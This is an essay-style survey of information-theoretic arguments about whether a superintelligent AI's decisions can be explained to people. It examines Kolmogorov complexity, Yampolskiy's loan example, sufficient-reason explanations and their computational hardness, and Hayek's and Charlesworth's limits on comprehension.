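# Whether a superintelligent system's decisions can be explained to people: arguments from information theory

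## The argument and the measure of complexity it uses

Explainability is the extent to which people can understand why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces its outputs. Most AI systems today are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a very long series of simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers a network multiplies by are called its weights. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than engineers choosing them by hand. It starts from random values and adjusts them little by little until the network does well on a large collection of examples. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of weights or more, and someone with access to them can read every one without learning why the model gave a particular answer.

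Researchers have built many tools for explaining AI systems. Fewer have studied whether explanation has a limit in principle, especially for a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. They use information theory, the mathematics of how many binary digits (bits) a description needs.

### The argument in steps

In outline the argument runs:

1. A system that performs well in a complicated world is itself complex.
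2. A perfect explanation of a system cannot be simpler than the system.
3. People can grasp only things below some level of complexity.
4. A sufficiently capable system lies above that level, so no person can grasp a perfect explanation of it.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends a version of this argument about advanced AI. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) and *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) turn related versions into theorems.

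The premises need different kinds of support. The premise that capable systems are complex is a claim about the world that could be true of some systems and false of others, while the premise that people grasp only simple things is a claim about human memory and attention. Rao handles the second premise by setting a complexity threshold and calling any explanation below it interpretable. Suzuki and Wang assume only that an explanation must be short for a person to understand it, because people can read and remember a limited amount of text. They allow that a short explanation may still baffle everyone. Their assumption is safer, and it is enough for an impossibility result.

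The premise about perfect explanations is mathematical and nearly true by definition. If someone could work out everything a system does from an explanation, the explanation is a description of the system, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest description. The argument is valid only if "complex" means the same thing in every step. A machine with billions of parts may have a very short description, so a premise about the number of parts would not establish how long an explanation must be.

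### Four things called explanation

The word "explanation" is just as slippery. Consider a route planner, the program in a car that picks a way from one address to another. A person who asks for an explanation of it might want any of the following:

- a specification of its behaviour, which gives the route it will return for every pair of addresses and every state of the traffic;
- an account of its mechanism, for example that it stores a map with travel times and searches outward from the starting point;
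- a reason for one decision, such as that it avoided the bridge this morning because the bridge was closed;
- a proof that a decision is right, which shows that no other route on the map is faster.

The argument is about specifications of behaviour. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if it meets two conditions. It must single out the system's behaviour from every other possible behaviour, and some fixed interpreting program must be able to calculate the system's outputs from the explanation and the input. For a system that acts partly by chance, the program must be able to calculate the probabilities of its outputs to any precision. Without the second condition, a serial number would qualify, because it also singles out one system. The same limit applies to a complete account of the system's mechanism, because anyone who has one can run it and obtain the behaviour.

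The argument largely does not apply to reasons for single decisions. The closed bridge explains the route for one trip but not what the planner does elsewhere. Rao distinguishes global explanations, which cover all inputs, from local ones, which cover one input or a small neighbourhood of inputs, and proves that local explanations can be much simpler. Most existing tools give partial explanations of this kind. The widely used method SHAP, for example, scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Suzuki and Wang note that such tools do not aim at complete faithfulness. A proof that a route is the fastest concerns the map, so a driver could check it without knowing anything about the planner. Its length depends on the difficulty of the routing problem.

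### Von Neumann's suggestion

The suspicion that very complicated things resist description is older than the mathematics now used to express it. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, raised it in a 1948 symposium talk in Pasadena, published as *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. His example was the recognition of triangles. One can easily describe how an organism might class two straight-sided triangles together, then add triangles with curved sides, triangles with incomplete sides, and triangles indicated only by shading. Each addition is manageable, but the list keeps growing, and triangles are a tiny part of what people see as alike. Von Neumann thought the simplest way to define a visual analogy might be to describe the wiring of the visual part of the brain. He suggested that in such cases a real object might be "the simplest description of itself".

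Von Neumann went further in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He said that a description of what a simple machine does is shorter than a full diagram of the machine, but that for a very complicated machine the diagram is shorter. He credited this to a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Burks knew of no such theorem and wrote to Gödel, who guessed that von Neumann meant the result that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Gödel agreed that describing what a mechanism does can therefore require more abstract terms than describing the mechanism, but added that this "implies nothing as to the number of symbols necessary".

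Gödel offered a better illustration of von Neumann's remark: the universal Turing machine. This is an idealised computer that can imitate every other. No procedure can predict its behaviour in general, so a complete description of that behaviour would have to list every case and would never end. For finite machines, von Neumann's remark remained a conjecture. He also had no settled unit of complexity. In the same lectures, he proposed measuring a computer's complexity by counting its vacuum tubes.

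### Kolmogorov complexity

A better unit came in the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed to measure an object by the computer programs that produce it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of digits x as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. In symbols,

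K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

where p ranges over programs and U is a fixed general-purpose computer.

The Python program `print("01"*500000)` produces a million binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. It has 18 characters, or 144 bits at eight bits per character. A sequence ten times as long needs one more character. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) states that, in general, the description of n repetitions grows only by about the logarithm of n.

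Suppose a fair coin is tossed a million times and the results are recorded with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A program can always print the record by containing it, which takes a million bits plus a small overhead (about 40 bits, in one standard code, to mark where the data end). Almost certainly no program is noticeably shorter. A string with no description noticeably shorter than itself is called incompressible. Some compressible strings look random. For example, the first million binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a short program computes them, so their complexity is tiny.

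The measure depends on the choice of programming language, but only up to a constant, a result called the invariance theorem. To turn the shortest Java program for a string into a Lisp program, it is enough to put a Java translator written in Lisp in front of it. The translator has the same length whatever the string is, so the string's complexity in Lisp exceeds its complexity in Java by at most that length. The same reasoning works in the other direction.

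The theorem puts no upper limit on the constant, which can matter a great deal for short strings, including explanations. A translator of one megabyte, or eight million bits, is negligible compared with an AI system of many gigabytes. But von Neumann estimated that a printed page holds about 20,000 bits, so the translator would fill 400 pages, far more than most explanations that people read. Whether an explanation counts as short therefore depends heavily on the language and background knowledge its reader already has, which the theory does not quantify.

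### Why most strings have no short description

The claim about coin tosses follows from counting. Programs are themselves strings of bits. There is one string of length zero, there are two of length one, four of length two, and so on, so the number of programs with fewer than m bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−c) of the 2^n strings of length n can have a program shorter than n − c bits. Dividing by 2^n shows that fewer than one string in 2^c can be shortened by more than c bits.

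For c = 10, that is fewer than one string in 1,024, and for c = 20, fewer than one in a million. So the chance that some program shortens the record of a million coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* gives the equivalent result that at least half of all strings of a given length cannot be shortened by more than one bit, and at least three-quarters cannot be shortened by more than two.

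Counting does not identify which strings are incompressible, and no general method can, because no program computes K(x) for every x. If one did, a second program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least m. The second program would consist of the first program, a short loop and the number m. Writing m down takes about 2 log m bits, and the rest has a fixed length, so for large enough m the second program would be shorter than m bits. It would then print a string that no program shorter than m bits can print, which is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

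Any file-compression program gives an upper limit on a string's complexity. A longer search may find a lower one, but in general nobody can tell whether it is the lowest. Lower limits are far harder to establish. Chaitin proved that for any fixed system of axioms there is a number L such that no particular string can be proved, within that system, to have complexity greater than L. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the most advanced AI models have encoded terabytes.

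That is a problem for the argument's opening premise, that a capable system is complex. Nobody can prove that generating the weights of a particular large network takes a program longer than, say, a million bits. The premise has to rest on something else, such as an assumption about the world in which the system performs well.

### From strings to trained networks

An AI system responds to inputs, so Rao treats it as a function f, a rule that assigns an output to every input, rather than as a single string. Rao defines K(f) as the length of the shortest program that gives the output f(x) for every input x. Language models choose words partly by chance, so Suzuki and Wang treat the random numbers as a further input, which makes the model an ordinary computable function.

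If a function has finitely many possible inputs, one can write it as a table and apply the counting argument to the table. A function that returns yes or no for every 20-bit input has a table of 2^20, or 1,048,576, answers. Nearly all such functions need programs of about a million bits. The function that tests whether a number is even has a table of the same size, but a one-line program can compute it.

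Rao uses the same count to show how few functions a limited mind could cover. Descriptions of up to k bits can specify at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions, a share of all possible functions that approaches zero as inputs get larger. But training favours functions that capture regularities in the data rather than drawing functions at random, and those regularities make short descriptions possible. The counting argument alone is therefore no reason to think that a given trained network is incompressible.

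The network's function also differs from its weights. Swapping two units inside a network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs, so some of the information in the list is irrelevant to behaviour. The bits of an ordinary program are easy to count, but, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes, it is less clear how to quantify the complexity of the function a network computes. Two approaches do give upper bounds on that complexity.

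The size of a network's weights file gives an upper bound on K(f), the complexity of the function the network computes. A program containing the weights and a fixed routine for running the network computes the same function, so K(f) is at most the size of the file plus a constant. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, that is 16 billion bits, or two gigabytes, plus the constant. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, tightens the bound for networks in which most weights are zero by listing only the nonzero weights and their positions. Engineers can also round weights to four bits or fewer with little loss of performance, but the rounded network computes a slightly different function, and the size of the smaller file bounds the complexity of that function, not the original.

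The other bound comes from the training run. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a sender and a receiver who agree on the network's layout, its starting weights and the training procedure. Once the receiver has all the training data, he can replay the training and get the same final weights without being sent them. The random starting weights add almost nothing to the length of the description, because a standard generator produces them from one short number, the seed. If the replay repeats the arithmetic exactly, the network's complexity is at most the combined length of the training program, the data and the seed, plus a constant.

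For some systems this second bound is much lower. AlphaZero, a program from 2018 that reached superhuman strength at board games, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its networks are large, but Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of the games and the training procedure are short. The Kolmogorov complexity of the trained player is therefore small. The premise that a capable system must be complex fails in this case, if "complex" has the meaning that the rest of the argument requires.

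Language models train on so much text that the data may take more space to store than the weights. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, measured this on models with 100 million weights trained on two billion tokens, the units into which such models divide their data. Even after compression, the exact training data took more space than the weights at 32 bits each.

Their own method does much better. They train a "student" network on samples it generates itself, while a stronger "teacher" network selects which samples the student learns from. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate the samples, so a description of the student needs to record only the selections, which take few bits where the two networks already agree. For language models whose size and amount of data were chosen to make the best use of a given amount of computation, the description came to about one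 bit per weight. Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same level of performance, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. The count covers the student exactly but the teacher only approximately, so it does not carry over directly to a network trained in the ordinary way, though it does show that the number of weights is a bad proxy for complexity.

At one bit per weight, a model with a billion weights still has a description of 125 megabytes, or about 50,000 of von Neumann's printed pages. This is an upper bound, and a much shorter description may exist. But a shorter description probably wouldn't help anyone, because Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program and ignores how long it runs. For example, the rules of chess, the training code and the seed completely describe the trained AlphaZero, but a person who had read them would still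 have to repeat the training to find out what it would do in a given position. Finzi and colleagues regard ignoring running time as a defect, and propose measuring the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract.

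## A loan decision and Yampolskiy's claim that accurate explanations cannot be short

The argument is strongest when it concerns everything a system does, but Roman Yampolskiy also applies it to single decisions. His *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. He is concerned with a superintelligence acting in new and unrestricted domains, and he accepts that people can completely explain a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

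### The argument from the loan

Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that reads 100 descriptors of a loan applicant and answers yes or no. The bank could report all 100 descriptors together with the network's weights. That explanation would be exact, but it would amount to a copy of the model and be of no use to the applicant. Or the bank could name only the one or two most important descriptors. Yampolskiy calls that explanation inaccurate, because the others also contributed, and a decision based only on the top two might have been different.

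Yampolskiy then reduces explanation to lossless compression, which allows exact recovery of the original. A useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. He encodes each combination of data and model as an integer and appeals to the counting argument that no method shortens every string, so some of these integers have no shorter form.

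The system could avoid this problem by making only decisions that it can explain briefly. Yampolskiy answers that it would then fail to make the best decision, which could be unsafe. He also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some true statements about the natural numbers have no proof. If decisions correspond to conjectures about numbers, and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation.

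His position has changed little since. In a 2021 Future of Life Institute interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, he repeated the loan example and called the two-feature answer a "just so story". He conceded that the omitted part may not matter when the two parties are nearly equal in intelligence, but expected the loss to grow with the gap between them. His 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, has a chapter on the subject. In a February 2024 Future of Life Institute interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable*, he said that "the only explanation which is true is the model itself". He added that a list of the top ten reasons might be good enough for many purposes but could not guarantee perfect safety in a system that makes thousands of decisions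 a second. In September 2026 he said on the podcast The Great Simplification that a researcher may find one cell in a network that responds to faces and still learn nothing about the network as a whole.

### Trained weights are not random strings

Measurements of real models show that trained networks' weights can be compressed, although Yampolskiy's appeal to counting assumes they cannot. Many language models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent that gives the number's rough size, and seven for its remaining digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that the exponents use only about 40 of their 256 possible values and carry about 2.6 bits of information instead of eight. A compression method based on this finding shrinks the models to about 70% of their original size without losing any information. *ZipServ* (2026) found similar results in models from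 the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, where a 16-bit weight needs only about 10.6 bits. Methods that give up exact recovery use even fewer bits, as in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026).

These savings show that the step is logically invalid, but they barely help the applicant. At 10.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights still fills 1.3 gigabytes. These methods detect almost no pattern in the signs and remaining digits. A shorter description may exist, but nobody has a version of such a model that a person could read through.

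The larger problem is that the reduction changes the question from what information is relevant to one decision, which is what Yampolskiy asks, to how to compress the whole network without loss, including how it would treat every other applicant. *Impossibility theorems in AI*, a list of results that includes Yampolskiy's, quotes a relevant warning from Lipton. A proof that no method of type X solves a problem, Lipton says, is a reason to look hard at methods outside X, and people who offer such proofs are often careless about whether X covers every possibility. Here X is the class of descriptions from which one could rebuild the model, and a reason for one decision is outside that class.

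### When two features are enough

Suppose the loan network adds up a contribution from each descriptor and approves the loan if the total is zero or more. One applicant's income and repayment record together contribute +5. The other 98 descriptors together can shift the total by at most 1.5 in either direction. The lowest possible total is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, so the network approves the loan.

"Your income and repayment record were enough" is a short explanation, and it is exactly true of this decision because the network would approve anyone with those two values. Yampolskiy is right that the other 98 descriptors contributed to the score, but they could not have changed the decision, which is what the applicant asked about. The explanation leaves out the exact score and how the network treats people with other incomes, but these omissions don't make it false.

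In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study explanations of this type, which they call sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of features of an input that fixes the model's output whatever values the other features take. In their hypothetical example, a journal's software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of anything else in it.

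The loan example supports Yampolskiy if the numbers are different. Suppose each of the 98 other descriptors can lower the total by 0.1, though this applicant's values for them neither raise nor lower it. Together they could lower the total by 9.8, which is more than 5, so income and repayment record no longer guarantee approval. The explanation would also have to include 48 of the other descriptors, so that the 50 left out could lower the total by no more than 5. It would then contain 50 items, which is not short. Whether accuracy and brevity conflict therefore depends on how a particular network spreads influence over its inputs, and the counting argument has no bearing on that.

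The bank also has to check that the features it names are enough to determine the decision. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a standard credit dataset. The model is additive, like the one above. A separate small network turns each feature into a contribution, and the model sums the contributions. For one applicant, small changes to feature 15 or feature 18 can reverse a positive result, even though the contributions might suggest that feature 1 alone secures it. A bank that named only the top feature would be giving the kind of inaccurate explanation that Yampolskiy describes.

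### Networks with no short reason, or none that anyone can find

Some functions have no small sufficient reason. For example, a network might take 100 yes-or-no descriptors and approve the loan exactly when the number of yeses is even. Changing any one answer reverses the decision, so the only sufficient reason is the full list of 100 answers. Yet a single sentence describes the network completely. A sufficient reason can therefore be long when a full description is short, and vice versa.

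Deep networks combine features in complicated ways, so their decisions are not guaranteed to have small sufficient reasons. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, trained networks to mark a sufficient reason alongside each answer. For images of handwritten digits, the reasons covered 1.42% of the image on average, or about 11 of 784 pixels. When an attacking program altered the other pixels within set limits, the answer stayed the same in 99.28% of test cases. For film reviews, the reasons took up about half the text when random words replaced the rest, and the answer stayed the same about 96% of the time. A heavier penalty on length might shorten those reasons but could make them less faithful.

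A small reason may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Barceló and colleagues show that the search is easy for a model that adds up weighted features, because one can rank the features by how strongly each supports the decision and test whether the top few suffice. No such ranking works for networks with several layers. Even checking whether a given set of features suffices is "coNP-complete", which means that no known method avoids an exponentially long search in the worst case. With two of 100 yes-or-no features fixed, the other 98 can take about 3 × 10^29 combinations of values. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is even harder, because it involves searching over candidate sets and checking each one in this way.

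Accepting a reason larger than the smallest one does not make the problem easier in general. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that, for a network with n features, guaranteeing a reason within a factor of almost √n of the smallest is just as hard as finding the smallest. Requiring only that the named features fix the answer with high probability does not help either. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) lists hardness results for that version, some of them for simple decision trees.

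Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, trace the difficulty to interactions between features. In an additive network, the smallest sufficient reason takes few checks to find. If each term of the sum may depend on even a small fixed number of features together, finding it is as hard as for networks in general. In their example, a score has two terms, one depending on features 1 and 2 and the other on features 2 and 3. With features 1 and 3 fixed, the terms are −2 and +3 if feature 2 is 0, and +3 and −2 if it is 1. The score is +1 either way, so features 1 and 3 are a sufficient reason. Adding up the worst value of each term, as in the loan example, would give −4 and wrongly suggest that feature 2 could reverse the decision.

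These theorems are about the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, and about how hard it is to find a reason. They do not show that the reason, once found, is long or obscure. Finding the smallest reason is NP-complete, and so probably intractable in general, even for decision trees, which many people regard as the most readable models. But an applicant needs a short reason, not necessarily the shortest. Among 100 descriptors there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so a computer could go through every candidate of up to three features, though checking each one may be hard.

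Researchers have found ways to do the checks with less computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) replaces the network with a smaller one, built so that any sufficient reason for the small network is also one for the original, though perhaps longer than necessary. Refaeli and colleagues give efficient methods for networks whose interactions are few and overlap little. They also give efficient methods for a stricter standard, which accepts a reason only if it still holds under the pessimistic sum in their example. But Bassan and colleagues note that methods for general networks still work only on relatively small models. Nobody can currently certify reasons of this kind for a large language model.

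### The price of explainable decisions

In answering the proposal that a system make only explainable decisions, Yampolskiy assumes that some of the best decisions are unexplainable, which is what he set out to prove. One can measure how much accuracy such a system loses. When Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained networks to give short reasons, accuracy rose by 0.15% on the handwritten digits and fell by less than 1% on two language tasks. It fell by 1.96% on a set of small photographs and by 4.7% on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection.

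These figures show that requiring a system to explain its decisions makes them worse on some tasks but has a negligible effect on others. The figures don't rule out a larger loss for a system that does original science than for one that sorts photographs.

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

Gödel proved that for any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list, some true statements about the natural numbers cannot be proved from those axioms. Such a statement typically covers infinitely many cases, for example that a certain search will never succeed, however long it runs.

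"The network approves this application" is a much simpler kind of statement. The network reaches its answer in a finite number of steps, and a list of those steps is a proof that it gives that answer. The same holds for any computation that halts. If the loan network passes its 100 descriptors to 50 internal units and combines their results into one score, the list contains 100 × 50 + 50 = 5,050 multiplications and a similar number of additions. A person with a calculator could check it in a few days. For a language model with a billion weights, the list would contain roughly a billion multiplications for each token of output, and checking one token's multiplications at one per second would take more than 30 years. Gödel's theorem does not rule out either proof, so the remaining difficulty is length.

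Yampolskiy adds that his translation of decisions into conjectures need not preserve their meaning. But if it does not, we cannot conclude anything about a decision just because its paired conjecture has no proof.

He also considers a more ambitious kind of explanation, a proof that the decision was correct. His example is a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12, and that proof is finite as well. Whether a loan decision was the best one is a separate question from why the network made it. The answer depends on whether the applicant repays, which can't be proved in advance. Gödel's theorem does rule out proofs of some claims about unlimited ranges of cases, such as the claim that a program will eventually answer every possible input. But such claims can be about short programs too, and a superintelligence working from the same axioms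 couldn't prove them either.

### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reaches a stronger conclusion without counting strings. If someone could fully explain a large language model, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. Cheng equates such a set with an expert system, a type of program prominent in the 1980s that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. Expert systems have proved weaker than language models, so the rules cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption that it can be fully explained. Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that readable rules cannot capture.

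Historically, the rules people wrote by hand were weaker. The argument holds only if all readable rules are weaker, including those nobody has written yet. Cheng's own account of why expert systems failed, that specialists knew more than they could put into words, does not support that step. It describes a limit on what interviews can collect, and rules can come from other sources. *XNNTab* (2025), for instance, trains a network on tables of data and describes its internal features with rules that nobody wrote by hand and that average 2.4 conditions each. To follow one prediction, a reader has to inspect about 19 of 57 rules on one dataset and about three on another. These are small problems, and they leave open whether readable rules could ever match a language model.

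"Readable" is also ambiguous. Yampolskiy observes that one could in principle convert any neural network into a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. If "readable" means that a person can read each rule, that tree is readable and exactly as capable as the network. If it means that a person can read the whole set, Cheng has to show that no rule set small enough to read could do what a language model does, and the record of the 1980s cannot establish that. Even a sound proof that every readable rule set leaves something out would not establish that the missing part is the valuable part, since it might consist of the model's mistakes.

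Cheng's further defence uses the story of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the butcher's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment before. Cheng argues that the real obstacle is the way these variables continuously affect one another, rather than the number of conditions, and that separate rules cannot capture this even in principle. But Newton's law of gravitation describes bodies that continuously affect one another, and it fits on one line. A language model also runs on a digital computer, where a 16-bit weight can take at most 65,536 values and every step of the calculation follows a discrete rule. Cheng also concedes that, in theory, a thick enough manual could set out every branch of the butcher's skill, which makes the obstacle one of length.

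## Whether a human mind can understand a larger one

Whether an explanation is too long to understand depends on who is reading it. Several writers argue that human readers have a fixed limit, and that people therefore could not understand a mind much larger than their own, however well someone explained it.

### Hayek's classifying machine

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that no brain can fully explain itself. On his account, a brain explains something by building a model of it, and it builds models by classifying, which means responding in the same way to things it treats as alike and differently to others. He tried to prove that a classifying apparatus must be more complex than the objects it classifies.

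Hayek compares the complexity of an object with that of the apparatus that classifies it. He measures the object by the number of headings it is classified under, such as whether it is red and whether it is round, and the apparatus by the number of classes it must tell apart. Ten yes-or-no headings allow 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, so the object scores 10 and the apparatus 1,024. In his simplest example, a machine sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine must be able to respond to many. He concluded that an agent can explain only things less complex than itself. Explaining the human brain in detail would take a more complex brain, which could not explain itself either.

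This conclusion doesn't follow, because the two scores are counts of different things. An object with ten yes-or-no features is one of 1,024 possible objects, and a machine with ten detectors can tell them all apart. The object and the machine both score 1,024 if we count possibilities, and both score ten if we count features and detectors. Even a device as simple as a kitchen scale can distinguish thousands of weights with a spring and a dial.

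Hayek also describes a calculating machine that can show numbers up to 999,999,999. He says nobody could use it to work out how many different calculations it can perform, since 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers add up to that highest figure alone. Counting every pair whose sum fits on the display gives about 2.5 × 10^17, which is too long to display. But someone could still calculate that number on the same machine in two parts and write them down.

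A system can contain a complete description of itself without contradiction. For example, programmers write short programs that print their own full text. Hayek's argument holds only as a limit on storage. A memory cannot hold an exact copy of an equally large, incompressible memory and still have room for anything else, so nobody could keep in mind the complete state of a brain like their own.

Lewis (2017) classes Hayek's main argument against reducing mind to matter as computational because it rests on the brain's limited capacity, not on some property that physical parts could never produce. Hayek saw that tools can make up for a lack of capacity. He thought that people who knew the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that predicted the brain's behaviour in detail, just as they build calculators whose results they cannot foresee.

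Hayek's distinction between explaining a principle and explaining the detail is more useful than his proof. An explanation of the principle covers what all things of a kind have in common. Most people can explain roughly how a clock moves its hands at a constant speed without being able to say where the hands of a particular clock will be at a given moment. Physicists know how waves form and travel on water, but Hayek doubted that anyone would ever predict the shape of one wave at one spot on the ocean. He thought people could explain the brain in principle, and offered his own theory as a sketch of how. A complete specification of an AI system's behaviour is an explanation of the detail, so even a sound version of his limit would not rule out explanations of the principle.

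### Yampolskiy's arguments from human limits

Yampolskiy's second claim, after unexplainability, is what he calls incomprehensibility: for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He compares adults facing a superintelligence to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and hears about a seed and an egg. He also gives four specific arguments.

A human mind can be in only finitely many states, and some possible minds can be in far more. The pigeonhole principle says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole must hold two or more pigeons. A human mind therefore cannot have a separate state for each state of such a larger mind. Yampolskiy infers that we could never fully understand it.

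Understanding a system does not require a separate mental state for each of its states. There are 10^16 pairs of eight-digit numbers, if we allow leading zeros, and going through them at one pair a second would take about 300 million years. A child who knows the sums of single digits and the rule for carrying can add any pair and explain why the method works.

It is also unclear whether today's AI models have more states than human brains do. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives an upper bound of 5 × 10^14 bits on the brain's storage, based on about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, at about 5 bits each. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, about a thirtieth as much. People cannot use their synapses as blank storage for a model's weights, but the pigeonhole argument depends only on the number of states, not on whether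 people can use them this way.

Yampolskiy's second argument is that people hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. Short-term memory limits what a person can consider at one moment, but not what they can work through with notes. People also learn to treat a group of items as one, as a reader does with the letters of a word. The limit matters more when many things interact and must be considered together.

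The third argument is that people cannot understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever tested that high. Yampolskiy thinks the practical limit may be much lower. Test designers set the average IQ at 100 and, usually, the standard deviation at 15, so 250 is ten standard deviations above the mean. If scores followed the bell curve that far, about one person in 10^23 would reach it, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived. An IQ score places someone relative to other people who took the test. Since nobody has scored 250, the number does not correspond to any measured ability. Nor does any test measure the IQ needed to understand a concept.

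Yampolskiy supports the argument with American graduate applicants' scores on a quantitative test, which average 163 for mathematical sciences and 148 for history. Those averages reflect who applies for which subject, and they don't establish what a historian could learn in ten years of study.

Yampolskiy's last argument comes from automata theory, which ranks idealised machines by the sets of strings they can recognise. The simplest, a finite automaton, has a fixed number of states and no other memory, so it cannot check whether an arbitrarily long row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing ones. If it has 50 states, two different numbers of opening brackets between 0 and 50 must leave it in the same state, and it will then accept or reject the same closing brackets in both cases. A machine that also has a stack for memory can do the check. Yampolskiy argues that people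 will similarly be unable to comprehend some of a superintelligence's explanations.

But a person with a pencil can keep a tally of the brackets, and so is not a fixed finite automaton. Alan Turing based his machine, the most powerful in the ranking, on a person writing symbols on squared paper. Every real computer has finite memory, so it is in the same formal class as a person with a finite supply of paper. The difference between people and superintelligent machines is therefore one of speed and storage, and Yampolskiy concedes that the two are in the same class "given infinite time".

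### What Charlesworth proved

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth, first published in 2006. It concerns the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for all programs. In *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Charlesworth considers an agent A, which may be a person, a team or a machine, and software S that gives verdicts on whether programs halt. The theorem is that if A can correctly deduce certain facts about S's correctness, A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's ability to solve halting problems.

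The assumptions are demanding. For every program P, A must be able to prove either that S makes an error about P or that it doesn't. A must be able to give a proof of S's answer whenever one exists, and to prove that S's answers are always verdicts on the question asked. A must also be able to draw a few simple consequences from these results. All the proofs must be formal, in a system that includes ordinary arithmetic and proves no false arithmetical statement. A may be wrong about everything except S.

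The proof uses a program S′ that runs S to determine whether S′ itself will halt, then does the opposite of what S answers. If S never answers, S′ runs forever. S therefore either gives a wrong answer about S′ or gives none, and by assumption A can prove whether S is wrong. If S is wrong, A works out what S answered and gives the opposite answer. If S isn't wrong, it must have given no answer, so A can correctly conclude that S′ never halts, which S failed to do.

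If S accurately simulates A, then S has A's ability. A therefore cannot correctly deduce that S lacks that ability, so A cannot satisfy the assumptions. The same holds if S is better than A at halting problems, so the theorem might apply to superintelligence. Charlesworth needs a further premise to conclude that no agent fully understands itself. This premise, taken from a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, is that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Charlesworth takes no position on whether the premise is true.

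These deductions are much harder than ordinary understanding. For example, anyone can completely understand a one-line program that answers "halts" to every question. But to prove whether its answer is wrong for every program P, an agent would have to determine whether each P halts, and Turing showed that no fixed procedure can do that. An agent that works by a fixed procedure therefore fails Charlesworth's assumptions even for this simple program, so failing them for a superintelligence would be weak evidence that the superintelligence is incomprehensible.

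### An energy limit on understanding

In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, Li (2026) argues for a limit based on physics. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. An agent with a power supply P can therefore erase at most P/(kT ln 2) bits per second. Li postulates that this bound also limits thought, so that an agent can grasp a change from one state to another as a single step only if the Kolmogorov complexity of the change is below the bound for the time available. Li calls the set of changes within the bound the agent's "intelligence horizon".

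A superintelligence with a larger power supply would have a wider horizon. Li argues that people could check that its decisions succeeded but could never know why. Li's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as decisive.

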